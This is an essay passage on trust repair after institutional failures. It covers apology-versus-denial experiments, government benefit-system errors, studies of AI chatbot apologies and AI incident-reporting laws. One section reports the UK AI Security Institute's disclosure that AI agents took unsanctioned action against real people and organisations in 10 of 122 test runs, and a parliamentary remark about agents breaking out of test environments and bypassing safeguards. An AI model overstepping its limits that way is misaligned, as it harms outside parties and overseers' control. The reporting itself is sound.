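In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found the applicant guilty or innocent. Students generally trusted her more after a guilty ruling if she had apologized than if she had denied the accusation, but after an innocent ruling they trusted her more if she had denied it. When the board confirmed a deliberate violation, however, most of their ratings were about the same whether she had falsely denied it or confessed. Kim and colleagues warn that this gives guilty people an incentive to deny.

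Politicians may face the same incentive. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Sigal and colleagues in which participants watched a debate between two candidates, one of whom accused the other of sexual or financial misconduct. The accused candidate won more votes and seemed more honest after denying the accusation than after apologizing.

### How a cover-up changes the failure

Every version of the interview concerned the same incorrect tax return, and only the explanation made it a failure of competence or of integrity. A faulty government program can likewise change from a failure of competence to one of integrity. If an agency discovers in the first month that its program rejects valid claims, it can apologize for a mistake. But if it says nothing until a newspaper reports the problem two years later, it also admits by apologizing that officials knew.

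Once officials have lied about a failure, a sincere apology may do little for trust, and the experiments suggest that they lose little more by continuing to lie. This is a reason to admit a fault early, before anyone has lied about it, and for courts and legislatures to punish concealment, since the public may not punish it enough. A false denial by an agency can also prolong the harm, as in the Australian and Dutch cases.

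Officials often decline to comment during an investigation or lawsuit. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, tested this response in two laboratory studies with participants from two countries. It worked poorly after failures of both competence and integrity. Declining to comment neither disputes guilt, as a denial does, nor promises improvement, as an apology does. An agency that does not yet know the cause could avoid some of this damage by saying what it has stopped and when it will report its findings.

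These studies may not apply well to government. The participants in the 2004 experiments were students judging one stranger, whereas claimants may have dealt with an agency for years. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Bottom and colleagues in which admitting fault did more to restore cooperation after short interactions, but denial could do more after long ones. Fuoli et al. also note that crisis communication researchers have generally regarded apology as the best way to restore a company's image, while trust experiments have found that it can backfire if the violation was deliberate.

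### Apologies from machines

Researchers have also tested apologies that an AI system delivers itself. *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat-based assistant. They trusted the assistant significantly more if it told them about its mistakes than if it did not try to repair their trust.

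The content of the apology matters too. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared routine chatbot apologies with ones that explained the error or acknowledged the user's feelings. They generally preferred an explanation, but after a biased answer they favored acknowledgment of the user's feelings, and after a fabricated answer they had no clear preference. The study measured preferences, so it does not show how much trust any of the apologies restored.

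In an experiment with 261 people, summarized by TU Dortmund, conversational AI agents responded to a simulated failure either in a human-like way or by explaining what had happened. The two approaches restored reported trust about equally well, but significantly more people kept using the system after an explanation. An agency that measured only trust would have missed this difference. For claimants who have to keep using a service, a good explanation may matter more for helping them decide which results to check or appeal than for encouraging continued use.

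An explanation can also shift the blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people used AI agents that made errors and then blamed either themselves or others. Participants considered the agents more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors when the agents accepted the blame and apologized sincerely. The sample is too small to settle whether blaming an outside cause helps or hurts. It may help in some cases, particularly if listeners cannot check the account. People who believe bad data caused an error have less reason to doubt the program that processed it.

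If the outside cause is real, the agency should identify it, because people need to know what to fix. If it is false, blaming it persuades people to rely on a system that will probably fail again, and may direct blame at someone innocent. A half-truth can do the same harm. Michigan could have said accurately that employers had reported wages by the quarter, but that would have left out the agency's own choice to average them. An explanation that restored trust in an experiment by misleading people would therefore be a bad model for government, even if nobody discovered the deception.

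An agency's apology can also commit it to action in a way that a machine's cannot. A chatbot can say it will do better, but its apology does not change the model. Officials can withdraw a rule, return money and report on whether they have done so, and claimants and courts can then hold them to their promises.

The reasoning about competence also applies better to the agency than to the program. People forgive a skilled worker's bad day because they expect the next day to be better, but a faulty program will not improve until someone changes it. An agency can show that it has changed the program by publishing the old rule, the new rule and the results of both on the same cases, while an apology in the program's voice provides no evidence of a change.

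### Being first to report a failure

Crisis-communication researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organization discloses its own problem before anyone else does. The organization gives up the chance that the problem will stay hidden, but it can describe the problem in its own words and avoid looking as though it had to be caught.

In the LEGO experiment, early trust repair tended to work better than late repair, although reporting the mistake mattered whatever the timing. The benefit may come partly from limiting the damage, since a builder who learns of a wrong instruction at once has fewer bricks to take apart. Early notice also limits the damage for a claimant who learns of an error before the rent is due. Schilke and Reimann's workplace finding that exposure reduces trust more than admission does also suggests that early reporting helps.

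Some hospitals apply a similar principle to medical errors. They tell the patient what went wrong, apologize and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. A benefits agency could do the same, and the losses it caused are often easier to calculate because it has a record of the money it took. But a hospital usually deals with one injured patient at a time, while an agency may owe thousands of people because of a single rule. The agency would also need a different measure of success. A hospital can compare its lawsuits and legal costs before and after such a program, though a patient who accepts a payment may still avoid that hospital. A benefits claimant may be unable to afford a lawsuit and have no other agency to go to, so a fall in lawsuits would be weak evidence that an agency had regained trust.

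### A British institute reports its own incident

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that tests the most advanced AI models for the government, recently disclosed a failure of its own. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Staff ended the tests within about an hour of the alert. The institute found no resulting harm.

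AISI published its account in August. It alerted the software platform the agents had used, worked with the platform to notify users, and contacted other affected parties. It began checking past tests for similar behavior and planned an outside review by the research organization METR.

AISI was specific about its own mistakes in the account. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. In the 2004 experiments, an apology meant accepting responsibility and expressing regret. AISI accepted responsibility for these decisions but did not express regret in its account. It also said that the institute existed to uncover such behavior, so readers could see the incident as a failure of containment, a successful test or both.

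AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed tests. On October 1, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. On October 23, AISI (2026) published an investigation of how the models' failure to respect their limits had contributed to the incident. Reporting in stages let the institute disclose the incident before it fully understood the cause.

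The August account includes no measure of public trust. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that trust in AI had been damaged by recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. The report's summary gives no survey figures to support this judgment. These members of Parliament also called AISI's work "invaluable" and wanted it protected and strengthened, so the institute still had their support after the disclosure. This is weak evidence that candor helps, because nobody can observe how the committee would have reacted to a leak.

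The case is also easier than a benefits scandal because the institute stopped the activity quickly and found no injured members of the public to compensate. A risky experiment is a more understandable failure for a testing body than a false accusation is for a welfare office.

### From suspension to independent review

An agency that has wrongly accused people has to do more than explain itself. The evidence for paying them and correcting errors comes mostly from the harm these steps prevent, because the experiments on apology varied what someone said and did not test either step.

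The agency should first suspend the harmful step, because every further decision may add a victim. It should not necessarily shut down the whole service, since halting all benefit payments could hurt more people than the original error. It also has to stop acting on decisions already made. Michigan switched off automatic fraud findings 17 months before it agreed to stop collecting on unreviewed ones. In those months, people the program had already accused could still lose wages or tax refunds.

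The agency then has to notify the people affected, including those who never complained. A letter that only invites people to request a review would leave out anyone who has moved, does not understand it or no longer trusts the sender. If 34,000 people had a wrong decision on file and 30 percent answered the letter, 23,800 people would still have a wrong decision on file even if the agency corrected the record of everyone who replied. The agency should therefore correct the records without waiting for requests, then write to tell people it has done so.

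An institution correcting past decisions has to choose between speed and precision. If Michigan had canceled all 40,195 computer-made fraud findings at once instead of reviewing them, it would have cleared about 34,000 wrong or unsupported accusations and dropped about 6,000 that it could have upheld. Michigan did not know these totals in advance, but it could have estimated the share of wrong or unsupported findings to within about 3.5 percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 400 cases.

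Mass reversal is most attractive when most decisions are wrong and further delay would do serious harm. England chose it for the 2020 A-level results, although this resulted in many generous grades. If a sample showed that only 5 percent of decisions were wrong, canceling every decision would create more errors than it removed, so case-by-case review would make more sense. The agency could still suspend collection during the review.

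Returning wrongly taken money is part of correcting the decision. Compensation goes further by covering the harm caused by the loss, such as an eviction after wages were seized. The $20 million settlement in Michigan averages $6,250 for each of about 3,200 people, before any legal fees are deducted.

A prompt payment might do more for trust than the same sum after a long lawsuit, because it would show that officials accept responsibility even when doing so disadvantages them. None of the apology experiments tested this. The agency owes victims the money whether or not it changes their opinion of the agency.

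Some experimental evidence supports independent review. In the second study by Kim and colleagues, when the accountancy board found the applicant innocent, every rating of her improved strongly, beyond the effect of anything she had said for herself. An agency's statement that it has fixed a program has the same weakness as the applicant's denial, because the speaker benefits from being believed. An outside reviewer with access to the records can confirm that the fix worked or reveal that it didn't.

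A review can also uncover worse conduct than the public knew about, so an agency cannot count on an immediate gain in trust. Australia's royal commission brought no immediate rise in trust in Centrelink, but it established what officials had known, which an internal review might not have done.

### Legal duties to report failures

If disclosure is voluntary, an agency may stay silent when that is convenient. Some new laws require organizations to report AI failures, but most of these laws target AI developers.

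Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they occur. High-risk systems include many used in law enforcement, education and access to essential services. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, so a public agency can be a provider. If an agency only uses a vendor's product, this article requires the vendor to report.

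California and New York have laws for large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI. These are the deadlines for reporting.

| Law and type of incident | Latest deadline |
|---|---|
| EU, most serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU, a person's death | 10 days |
| EU, widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| California, critical safety incident | 15 days |
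| New York, critical safety incident | 72 hours |

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither would normally apply to a state benefits agency, which uses AI but does not develop frontier models.

A 2026 amendment to the European Union's AI Act postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, as the revised *Article 113* sets out. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, lists delays in technical standards among the reasons. The duty to report incidents will therefore apply from December 2, 2027, for uses such as education, law enforcement and essential services, according to the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. For AI in regulated products, it will apply from August 2, 2028. Older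 guides give August 2, 2026, which was the Act's general date of application.

*Article 73* also allows a provider that does not yet know the full cause of a failure to submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later. The provider must investigate and correct the fault, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. An agency with a similar rule could switch off a faulty program at once and keep a copy of the code and records for investigators.

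According to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), incident reporting is meant to detect risks early, ensure accountability and build public trust. Confidential reports to regulators can achieve the first two aims, but people who never hear of a report have no reason to change their view of an agency. The reporting duty also might not cover harmful rule-based software like MiDAS, because the AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce its outputs.

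Britain has no mandatory incident reporting for advanced AI, though the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to introduce it. AISI therefore had no general legal duty of this kind to make its disclosure. After another failure like MiDAS, the public in Michigan would likewise depend on auditors, courts, journalists and the agency's willingness to speak about it.
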